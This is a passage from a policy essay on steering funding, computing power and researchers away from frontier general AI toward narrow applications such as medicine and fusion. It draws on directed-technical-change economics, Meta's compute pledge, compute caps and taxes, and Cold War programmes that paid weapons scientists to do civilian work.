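| Games | High within games: AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players | Low in play, high if used in combat: AI has flown a modified F-16 | High for open worlds: SIMA 2 trains a Gemini-based agent. Low for a single simple game |
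| Energy | Medium: precise plasma control for about a second, but no fusion power plant yet | Medium: a regional blackout | Low for control software, high for power supply: Google will buy 200 megawatts |
| Space | Medium to high: Perseverance's navigation and the detection of untracked ships | High: military targeting or lasting orbital debris | Low for rovers and images, high for launch: SpaceX owns xAI and plans orbital data centres |
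| Medicine | High: AlphaFold's accuracy and the Swedish screening trial | Highest: deliberate misuse of biology | Low for protein and scan models, higher for projects that train general models |

Medicine is the best choice for someone who cares mainly about achievement and low feedback, provided that funders take biological misuse seriously. Reading medical scans avoids most of that danger, so a cautious funder might prefer it to protein design, even though protein design could produce larger benefits.

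The feedback scores vary so much within each field that the choice of project may matter more than the choice of field. For each proposal, a funder could ask whether a frontier developer would pay for the result. A developer might pay for a thousand varied game worlds with automatic scoring, but probably not for a model that reads mammograms.

Grants could also require researchers to train on data from one field instead of adapting a general model. The resulting models would perform somewhat worse where general knowledge helps, and the requirement would exclude most work in mathematics. Paying universities and public laboratories would keep the resulting skills and computers outside frontier companies, at least initially. In September, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) announced one example of public capacity, a link between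 British and American fusion supercomputers.

Game studios could reduce feedback by refusing to license their games to AI developers, or by forbidding the games' use in training general agents. DeepMind, for example, licensed commercial games to train SIMA 2. These limits will become less effective as generated worlds like Genie's improve.

Publishing results openly makes feedback harder to control. For instance, the chip company Great Sky used data from DeepMind's free TORAX simulator to test a new AI chip for fusion. In Business News This Week's *Great Sky’s High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas*, the company also presents the technology as an answer to the costs of AI data centres. Keeping TORAX private might have prevented this small piece of feedback, but it would also have denied other fusion researchers the simulator.

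Grant conditions are least effective for electricity. A funder could insist that a new plant sell only to hospitals and homes, but those customers would then stop using power from other plants, and data centres could buy that power instead. Preventing this would require a limit on the data centres themselves.

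## Moving the money and the computing power

A foundation can choose its own projects, but companies spend far more on general AI than any foundation can offer, and they expect to profit from it. Moving that money means changing which research is profitable. Economists study this in the theory of directed technical change, which covers how prices, taxes, subsidies and market size determine which technologies people invent. Much of their evidence comes from energy, where governments have spent decades trying to draw inventors away from fossil fuels.

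### Why research keeps going to the leading technology

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) model an economy that can produce its goods with a clean technology or a dirty one. A fixed number of scientists choose to work on whichever technology would make a successful invention more profitable.

An invention earns more when more people work with the technology, because its market is larger. It also earns more when the technology is already good, since scientists build on past knowledge and a 10% improvement to a good engine is worth more than the same improvement to a poor one. But the weaker technology produces less, so its output is scarcer and sells for more, which makes improving it more profitable.

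Whether scarcity outweighs the other two effects depends on how easily buyers can switch, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the price of dirty goods relative to clean ones lowers the relative quantity that people buy by about 3%. When scientists are equally productive in both fields, the model gives roughly:

profit from a dirty invention ÷ profit from a clean one = (A_d ÷ A_c)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

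Here A_d and A_c are the quality of the dirty and clean technologies, and α is the share of production income that goes to machines, which is one third in the paper's numerical examples. If the dirty technology is twice as good and ε is 3, a dirty invention earns about 2.5 times as much as a clean one, so every scientist works on the dirty technology. If it improves by 2% a year while the clean one stands still, after 35 years it is four times as good and a dirty invention earns 6.3 times as much. The field becomes locked into the dirty technology without anyone having made a mistake, and switching gets more expensive every year.

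A tax on the dirty technology shrinks its market and can redirect research by itself. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues still recommend adding a research subsidy for the clean technology, because there are two separate problems. Pollution harms people who had no part in the sale, and the tax corrects for that. A scientist who slightly improves a weak clean technology also makes the next scientist's work easier but earns nothing for doing so, and the subsidy corrects for that. A government that used only a tax would have to set it much higher, and people would lose cheap energy before the replacement was ready. If the technologies are close enough substitutes, the subsidy can end once the clean one leads, because lock-in then favours it.

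None of this works when ε is below 1, because the technologies are then complements, which people use together, like printers and ink. Improving one increases demand for the other, so subsidizing the clean technology also increases use of the dirty one.

### What fuel prices, carbon permits and solar subsidies achieved

Car makers offer a good test because the same companies work on both petrol engines and their replacements. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, collected car patents from 80 countries over several decades. They counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen patents as clean and combustion-engine patents as dirty. They calculated a fuel price for each company by averaging prices across countries, weighted by where the company had patented in the past, so two companies could face different prices in the same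 year.

Companies facing 10% higher fuel prices produced about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies with many past dirty patents also tended to file more of them, a sign of lock-in. In the paper's simulations, fuel prices had to rise 40% above their 2005 level for clean knowledge to catch up with dirty knowledge in about 15 years.

The European carbon market had a much smaller effect. Since 2005 it has required large plants to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared regulated companies with similar ones whose plants were too small to be covered. The market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10%, but those companies file few of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the total rose by less than 1%. The increase did not reduce the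 regulated companies' patenting of other technologies.

Solar power is a leading example of successful public support. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) examines why the cost of solar modules fell by 97% between 1980 and 2012. Public and private research contributed most over the whole period, but after 2001 the savings from larger factories were almost as important. Governments paid for part of the research and created much of the market that justified the factories. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2023) estimates that consumer subsidies raised worldwide adoption by 49% between 2010 and 2015, not counting the effect of the innovation they caused. One country's subsidy also increased adoption elsewhere, because manufacturers sold the improved panels worldwide.

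A government can start a subsidy alone more easily than a restriction, which rivals can undermine. But a cheap substitute doesn't remove the original technology while total demand keeps growing. Global emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024, decades after governments began supporting solar power.

### Why AI may not follow the same pattern

General AI is often an input to the fields that redirection would favour, whereas an electric motor replaces a petrol engine. Suppose a cancer laboratory receives $1 million to build a narrow model of tumour growth and spends $100,000 of it on a general coding assistant. A tenth of the money for narrow AI then becomes revenue for a frontier developer. In the model's terms, general and narrow AI are complements in that laboratory, even if they are substitutes in weather forecasting. Nobody has measured ε for AI, and it probably differs from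 field to field.

Narrow and general AI also share chips and training methods, so progress in one can help the other, whereas a better battery does little for a petrol engine. General AI has an unusually large market because one model can serve lawyers, programmers and chemists. A subsidy for AI in a single field therefore has to compete with demand from all of them.

Governments would also have to decide what to tax. They can measure litres of fuel and tonnes of carbon, but they have no comparable way to measure how general an AI system is. Compute is the closest proxy, but narrow projects use it too. The 2012 model assumes a fixed number of scientists, so each one who takes up clean research leaves dirty research, whereas AI companies can hire more people and buy more chips. The carbon market's results suggest that a subsidy for medical AI might increase medical AI without reducing general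 AI.

### AI that complements workers

Acemoglu applies similar reasoning to jobs in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), written with David Autor and Simon Johnson. They argue that companies put too much effort into AI that replaces workers and too little into AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. The second kind might recognise an unusual electrical fault and show an electrician how others have repaired it, so the electrician can do work that used to require a specialist.

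Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's most direct proposal is to tax labour and machines equally. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) put the effective US tax rate at more than 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. If those rates worked as simple surcharges, a worker who cost $100 before tax would cost $125, and software that did the same job for $110 would cost $115.50. The company would buy the software even though the worker was cheaper before tax. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also want public money for research on tools that complement workers, and a group of AI experts inside government who could judge whether schools and health programmes should buy such tools.

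Some evidence suggests that such tools work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour, and novices resolved 34% more. The agents still decided what to send. But the assistant ran on one of OpenAI's language models, so AI that complements workers isn't necessarily narrow. Spending on it may still fund general AI.

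The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, suggests in an essay published by Mint taxing companies' use of AI, measured in tokens, and giving credits for employee training. He argues that replacing staff brings AI companies revenue sooner, while redesigning jobs takes more time and thought but preserves stability.

Rajan also supports slowing the construction of data centres. He expects that if AI companies have less computing power to sell, their investors will limit how much of it goes into developing models. That could happen, but a company that believed the first to build a self-improving model would win everything might cut its customers' share instead. Rajan doubts that any lead would last, because he thinks competitors would follow within a month or two. His forecast depends on whether investors share that doubt.

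### How much money there is to move

AI investment is now larger than any of the alternatives. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Investors put $2.64 billion into private fusion companies in the year to July 2025, according to the Fusion Industry Association. The Space Foundation valued the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, and the research firm Newzoo forecast games revenue of about $189 billion for 2025.

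| Activity | Amount | Days of AI capital spending at $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Space economy, yearly revenue and public budgets | $613 billion | 224 |
| Games, yearly revenue | $189 billion | 69 |
| Private fusion, yearly investment | $2.64 billion | 1 |

The space and games figures mostly measure what customers and governments spend, so investment in new technology is far smaller. The fusion figure is the fairest comparison because it also measures investment. Even if yearly fusion funding has tripled since mid-2025, AI companies would spend that amount in three days. Meta alone has a 2026 capital budget of $145 billion, according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*. That is about 15 times all the private money fusion companies had raised by July 2025.

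Moving 1% of AI capital spending to fusion would transform the industry, if fusion companies could find enough engineers and magnets to use the money. But if shareholders stopped funding data centres, they would have no particular reason to fund fusion instead. Computing power is easier to redirect than money, because the chips that train language models can also run cancer models. Some recent proposals would therefore leave investment as it is and change what companies use the chips for.

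### What Meta has committed to

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that he fears a single self-improving AI could become more powerful than everyone else combined. But he also thinks that any laboratory that gives no substantial compute to recursive self-improvement will fall behind. He wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build so much computing capacity that they can use enough of it for self-improvement "to remain competitive" and still devote the "significant majority" to people's own goals.

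In a post on X in September, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that committing most compute to serving people is one of the best ways to develop AI safely. He said that Meta had made this commitment and that other laboratories could do the same. The Free Press Journal reported that the commitment covered most of Meta's computing capacity.

Neither text gives a starting date, defines what counts as serving people, or specifies a percentage, so a "significant majority" could be 60% or 90%. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but Zuckerberg gives them no role in checking how the company divides its chips. Under the August essay's plan, research on self-improvement would also continue at whatever level competition requires, so the pledge doesn't commit Meta to doing less of it.

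Advertising makes the pledge even harder to interpret. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that the essay never uses the word "advertising", although Meta earns $59.36 billion a quarter from it. According to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI, about half of Meta's chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements in mid-2025, and the other half were used for frontier AI. Meta could keep its pledge without reassigning any chips if it counted the first half as serving people and divided the second evenly between research and its AI products, since research would then take 25% of the total.

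Epoch AI adds that Meta moved sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025, so the split has probably changed. If only AI products count, Meta needs many more people to use them. Its personal agent, Muse, had fewer than a million daily users a few weeks after its September launch, according to Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse*.

Zuckerberg's reasoning also shows why using a majority of chips to serve customers may not be enough. He imagines a self-improving system that gets 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. If a company kept that advance inside a research division with 25% of its chips, the division would do about 33 times as much work as the 75% serving customers.

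### Thayer's 75% floor and the Genesis Mission

In November 2026, Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a policy based on this idea in Townhall. President Trump would convene the frontier developers and have each commit at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. Outside evaluators, whom the developers had already agreed to admit under a White House accord, would check compliance. Thayer also wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, to cure cancer before Trump's term ends.

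Thayer writes that by one estimate, which he doesn't name, frontier developers spend less than 40% of their compute on inference, which means running a finished model. The closest match is an Epoch AI analysis of reported figures for one company, Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference, just under 40% of the total.

If that is the origin, Thayer has applied one company's spending to the whole industry. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put OpenAI's inference share at 44%. Both are higher than Thayer's figure, and all three are from 2025. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) finds that demand for inference has been growing faster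 than the cost of training and research. Deloitte expects inference to reach about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. Deloitte's figure includes companies that train no models of their own, so it doesn't show how frontier developers divide their compute.

Thayer also describes all the remaining compute as part of the race toward recursive self-improvement, but that compute includes ordinary model training, failed experiments and safety research. Some inference, too, is part of AI research. Chips do inference when Anthropic's engineers have Claude run an experiment, and when a model generates the huge numbers of attempts that reinforcement learning requires. A rule based on the amount of inference would miss this work. Thayer's wording, which counts service to outsiders, would do better if evaluators could tell customers'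 jobs from internal ones, though even serving customers helps pay for the next model.

His other figure, $2.4 billion, comes from a White House announcement on October 8. He describes it as compute that several leading developers have committed to the Genesis Mission. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists eleven companies, led by the chip makers Nvidia, with $1 billion, and AMD, with $500 million. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. Those three frontier developers account for $500 million, or about a fifth of the total.

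The companies are giving AI tools as well as compute credits, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, and none of it is cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the White House didn't explain how the values were calculated or when the credits would arrive. OpenAI's whole pledge is worth about a day and a half of its planned compute spending for 2026, which is about $50 billion.

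The Genesis Mission is larger than these gifts. Trump launched it at the Department of Energy in November 2025, and the White House extended it to more than 15 agencies in July 2026, according to its *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Commits Over $5B To Genesis Mission* reports that it already covers childhood cancer and AI-assisted drug discovery. Narrow models need scientific data to learn from. The National Science Foundation is putting $100 million into scientific datasets for AI, modelled on the protein databank, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

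Other parts of the programme would appeal less to someone who wants safer AI. The Defense Department expects to contribute more than $1.5 billion over two years. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes plans to use AI agents in designing conventional and nuclear weapons components. It also describes a separate effort on semiconductor materials and manufacturing, which could eventually improve AI chips. Concentrating the mission on cancer would mean taking money from these projects or finding more.

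Thayer calls a cure for cancer by the end of Trump's term very doable, because biomedical research may now be short of computation rather than ideas. He acknowledges that Richard Nixon's war on cancer and Joe Biden's Cancer Moonshot both failed to deliver. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 26 months after Thayer wrote. The biotechnology industry's trade association found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to approval. More compute could help researchers choose better candidates, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years. Cancer is also many diseases, so a single cure is unlikely. A funder could reasonably support the programme for its long-term benefits and ignore the deadline.

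### Why a share rule weakens as companies grow

A percentage rule limits how a company divides its compute but not how much it has. Suppose a developer has 100 units and uses 60 for research. Requiring at least 75% to go to serving people leaves at most 25 for research, a cut of more than half. If the developer's total then triples to 300 units, the same rule allows 75 for research, more than the original 60.

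Research stays below its original level only until the total grows 2.4 times (60 ÷ 25). Frontier developers reach that point quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. At fourfold growth, research returns to 60 units in less than eight months.

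The rule would still make a difference, since the company in the example would otherwise use 180 of its 300 units for research. In effect it delays research by a fixed time. With s as the research share before the rule, c as the share the rule allows, and G as the yearly growth in total compute:

delay in years = ln(s ÷ c) ÷ ln(G)

If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, cutting research's share of it from 60% to 25% delays research by about 7.6 months. If the company already used two-thirds of its compute for customers, as Deloitte's industry figure might suggest, the delay would be only two and a half months. Slower growth would lengthen the delay, and at 1.5 times a year the same cut would hold research back by more than two years. Epoch AI doubts that fourfold growth can last once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, so growth may well slow. A government that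 chose a share rule would be relying on that slowdown for a longer delay.

The rule also rewards expansion. A company that wants another unit of research has to add three units for customers, and if those customers pay, the extra research costs it little. Zuckerberg's plan to build enough capacity for both aims fits this incentive. It also matters how capacity is measured, because a company could report enormous growth in its service to customers while the share of chips serving them stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing power in general.

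### A cap, a tax or a public buyer

The table shows how four policies would affect the company with 100 units. A 50% tax is assumed to raise the price of research compute by half. With its research budget held fixed, the company can then buy a third less compute.

| Policy | Research units now | Research units after the total triples |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 60 | 180 |
| At most 25% for research | 25 | 75 |
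| Absolute cap of 25 units | 25 | 25 |
| 50% tax on research compute | 40 | 120 |
| Public purchasing of narrow AI | about 60 | about 180 |

Of these, only an absolute cap limits research however large the company becomes. But Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and at that rate 25 units next year would do the work of 75 today. The cap would probably slow those gains too, since developers find better methods by running experiments. A separate cap for every company would also encourage investors to found more companies. A single cap for the whole industry, with permits that companies could trade as in Europe's carbon market, would avoid this.

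A tax lets each developer decide which research is worth the price. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a tax tends to work better than a cap when harm rises gradually with the activity, and that a cap tends to work better when harm rises steeply. Anyone who expects danger to jump once research passes some level therefore has reason to prefer a cap. A tax rate would also have to keep rising to hold research steady as companies grow, and nobody knows how strongly developers would respond to it. Companies that expect the winner to take the whole market might pay the tax and continue the research.

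Taxing the wrong activity could undo the policy. Final training runs accounted for less than half of research compute at each of three developers that Epoch AI examined, so a tax on those runs alone would miss most of the experiments. Rajan's tax on corporate token use might protect jobs, but because it would fall on customers, it would make serving them less profitable and could push compute back toward research, the opposite of what Thayer wants. Protecting workers and slowing self-improvement can therefore require opposite taxes, one on AI use and the other on research.

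The main advantage of a tax is the revenue it raises. OpenAI spent a reported $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and about half of it went to research. Under the table's assumptions, a 50% tax would have raised about $2.7 billion from OpenAI alone, slightly more than investors put into private fusion in a year. A government could spend that money on narrow AI, combining the tax and the subsidy that Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues recommend.

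Public purchasing works by enlarging the market for a product. A government promises to buy a product that meets its conditions, instead of paying for research in advance. In 2007, for example, donors pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that more than 150 million children received the vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They caution that without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of this the pledge caused.

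For AI, a health service could promise to pay for a tumour-detection system that passes a clinical trial, and require the developer to train it only on medical images. This suits redirection better than the Genesis Mission's credits, which scientists can spend on general models. The public also pays nothing if no product succeeds. But a purchase promise doesn't restrict general AI, and there are enough chips for a developer to supply both markets. Epoch AI estimates that five leading frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

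A cap raises the opposite problem, which is what to do with the chips it frees. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. A developer that had to cut its own research could similarly rent its spare chips to a competitor, so the limit would have to apply to whoever uses the chips, including tenants in other countries.

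## Moving the people

Chips can be reassigned quickly, but a researcher who has spent ten years on language models has to learn a new subject first, and may not want to. Economists have estimated the cost of such a change for medical scientists. After the Cold War, governments paid tens of thousands of weapons scientists to do civilian work.

### The price of a new subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. He used competitions run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Scientists normally propose their own topics to the NIH, but in a targeted competition the NIH sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Some scientists apply even though the subject is some distance from their past work, and others don't. Myers used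 these choices to work out how much money makes up for a given change of topic.

To measure the distance, Myers used an algorithm that compares two documents, a and b, by the topics they share:

similarity(a, b) = the sum, over all topics j, of w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 ÷ f(j))

Here f(j) is how common topic j is across all documents, and λ(j, x) depends on how often it occurs in document x. Multiplying the two weights turns the square root into 1 ÷ f(j), so rare topics count for much more. If dengue appears in one paper in 10,000 and vaccines in one in 100, sharing "dengue" adds 100 times as much to the score as sharing "vaccine", other things being equal.

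In the model, a scientist applies when the expected benefit is greater than the cost of entering. The benefit depends on the money available, the number of likely competitors and how close the subject is to the scientist's own. Closeness also affects the cost.

Myers found that a small change of direction, one standard deviation on his scale, requires four times the funding. In his example, a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could easily move to testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys. The NIH would have to offer about four times as much to make a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV equally attractive. An outsider would hardly notice the difference between these projects. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

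A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by about 30%, a shift that is common in the data, according to Myers (2019) in *Scientist led or mission oriented*. That is far more than the NIH's usual grants provide. Money also matters less than familiarity with the subject. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a competition's subject affects the decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile does.

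Even the scientists who won the grants did not change their research permanently. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed only because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. He knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus. But he also found that targeted competitions may attract more productive scientists, which could more than cover the extra cost.

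The $4 million is a research budget, not a salary, and moving an AI researcher could cost less or more. Biologists often need new equipment, and Myers notes that single pieces routinely cost over $100,000, whereas someone who moves from language models to protein models can keep using the same kind of chips and many of the same training methods. But an AI researcher might have to leave a company that pays many times what a university does, while Myers's scientists could change subject without changing employer.

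It may be cheaper to reach people before they specialise. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) cites evidence from the economist Richard Freeman that the number of American physics students responded strongly to physicists' pay. A funder could therefore offer doctoral places in narrow AI to students who have not yet chosen a field. This would have little effect on general AI for several years, because the people building it now would still be working on it.

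### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work

The closest precedent for moving a whole profession began when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% in three years. Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists had worked on missiles or on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 because he was desperate for work.

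The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister centre opened in Ukraine. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes how projects were approved. A team of scientists proposed a civilian project, such as a new cancer drug or a way to make reactors safer, and their own government had to approve it. American officials and scientists then checked that the work was sound, that it could not help anyone build weapons and that senior weapons scientists made up at least half the team.

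The centres paid the scientists directly, so the money did not pass through their institutes. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. By 2012 the ISTC had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That comes to about $11,600 per participant over 18 years.

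The change was less complete than the number of participants suggests. In 2000, about 6,500 senior weapons scientists worked on American-funded projects, between 9% and 22% of the estimated total. Three-quarters of them worked on the projects for four and a half months or less. A scientist who worked that long would have earned about $2,000. GAO found that auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year. The programme also could not reach some of the people it most wanted, because four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal.

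Two related American programmes had worse problems. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reported that most of the scientists paid under one of them were still working on Russian weapons and drawing a state salary for it. The other was meant to create civilian jobs in private companies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of that programme's projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists. One institute was supposed to have gained 350 jobs, but its staff could account for only 160, mostly part-time.

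So a programme meant to draw people out of weapons work had helped some weapons institutes stay open and hire. Something similar could happen if a foundation paid for a medical team inside a frontier developer. The team might do good work, but it could make the company more attractive to recruits who later moved to work on its general models. Paying for the same team at a hospital would avoid this.

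### Whether the payments kept scientists away from weapons

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes to find out whether the money worked. Half of them had received Western grants. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, the figure was 12% among scientists with Western grants and 25% among the rest. Grants from Russian sources made no such difference.

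Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing to go. Past work on weapons made no difference. Sixty-one percent of the whole sample said Western grants had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Scientists who say they would consider a job abroad may never take one. Those who win Western grants may also have better prospects at home or closer ties to the West, which could explain part of the gap. The ISTC programme paid for the survey that assessed it, and Russia's nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the scientists who knew most about nuclear weapons.

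Ganguli had a better way to separate the effect of a grant from the traits of the people who get one. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists doing basic research. Because speed mattered, the rule was simple. Applicants needed at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988 and had to meet a few other conditions. A scientist with two papers is probably much like one with three, so Ganguli could compare people just below the threshold with those just above it.

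Among scientists near the line, the grant more than doubled publications and made people more likely to stay in science. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study, found that the effects lasted. In the earlier version, the individual grant kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where they had fewer other sources of money, and reduced emigration only in Moscow. A second grant of $1,000, for the research teams of the best scientists, raised their publications but seems to have made it easier for them to emigrate.

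Myers's price for a 30% change of subject is 8,000 times the $500 that Soros paid. Part of the difference is that Soros's scientists stayed in their own subjects. The rest is mostly due to the other funding available to scientists. An American biologist who ignores a targeted grant can apply for another, while many Soviet scientists in 1993 had no other money. Russia's interest in the programmes also faded as the country recovered. A senior official at its atomic agency told GAO that the private-sector jobs programme was no longer relevant because the economy was strong. President Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would leave the ISTC, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. The centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015.

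The ISTC is therefore a poor guide to drawing AI researchers out of companies that are growing fast. It would be a better guide after a cap on general AI, when many researchers might lose their work at once. Modest grants, paid quickly and directly to individuals, could then keep them from taking their skills to a country without a cap. Even a successful programme might miss someone, though, and a 1996 assessment from the National Academies pointed out that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do damage even if no one else moved.

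### The Lucas Plan

Soviet scientists needed persuading, or at least paying, but the workers at Lucas Aerospace asked to make something else. The company was a British manufacturer that did about half its business with the military. It was cutting jobs in the mid-1970s, and the shop stewards, who represented the unions at its factories, wanted an alternative to layoffs. They wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions for ideas and got very few useful replies, so they sent a questionnaire to their own members.

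The resulting plan, published in 1976, listed about 150 products that the workforce could make with its existing skills and machines. They included heat pumps, kidney machines, a hybrid engine and a vehicle that could run on both roads and railways. Workers who had spent their careers on aircraft parts had worked out civilian uses for what they knew, the step that Myers found so expensive.

Management rejected the plan and said the company would stay in aerospace. The workers could not go ahead alone, because the company owned the factories and dealt with the customers. The workers built a few prototypes, including the road-rail vehicle, with help from outside engineers and colleges. In 1981 Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, an engineer who had helped lead the campaign.

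AI researchers who want to work on narrow systems face a similar obstacle if they stay in their current jobs, because their employer decides how its chips are used. Their advantage over the Lucas workers is that investors will often back them if they leave.

### What AI companies pay

The best-known pay offers came in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme, accepted about $250 million over four years. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's shares did extremely well. Meta called that description inaccurate.

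For comparison, the United States spent just over $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008 to contain the weapons expertise of the whole former Soviet Union, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. Even if the Tulloch figure was several times too high, no programme on the ISTC's scale could outbid Meta for more than a handful of people.

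Most AI researchers earn far less than this. Suppose a funder had to pay $1 million a year each to move 1,000 of them to work on narrow medical models. Five years of salaries would cost $5 billion, less than two days of AI capital spending at $1 trillion a year. A government could afford that, but the companies could also afford to raise pay to keep their staff. If they did, the funder would have to raise its offer too, and some of the public money would make AI researchers richer without moving them.

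Universities have been losing AI researchers to companies for years. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that about 70% of people who completed AI doctorates in 2020 went into industry, compared with 21% in 2004. Computing power is part of the reason, because university researchers may not be able to run the experiments that company staff run every day. Salary alone might not bring them back. A post in a public laboratory with its own large computing cluster would be more attractive, but a cluster large enough to draw frontier researchers could also be used to train general models unless the terms of the grant prohibited it.

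### Appeals to leave and what came of them

Since 2022, people worried about AI have tried to move researchers with arguments as well as money. In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace suggested persuading people to stop advancing AI. She also suggested helping those who already had doubts to act together, and raised the possibility of paying those who were not convinced.

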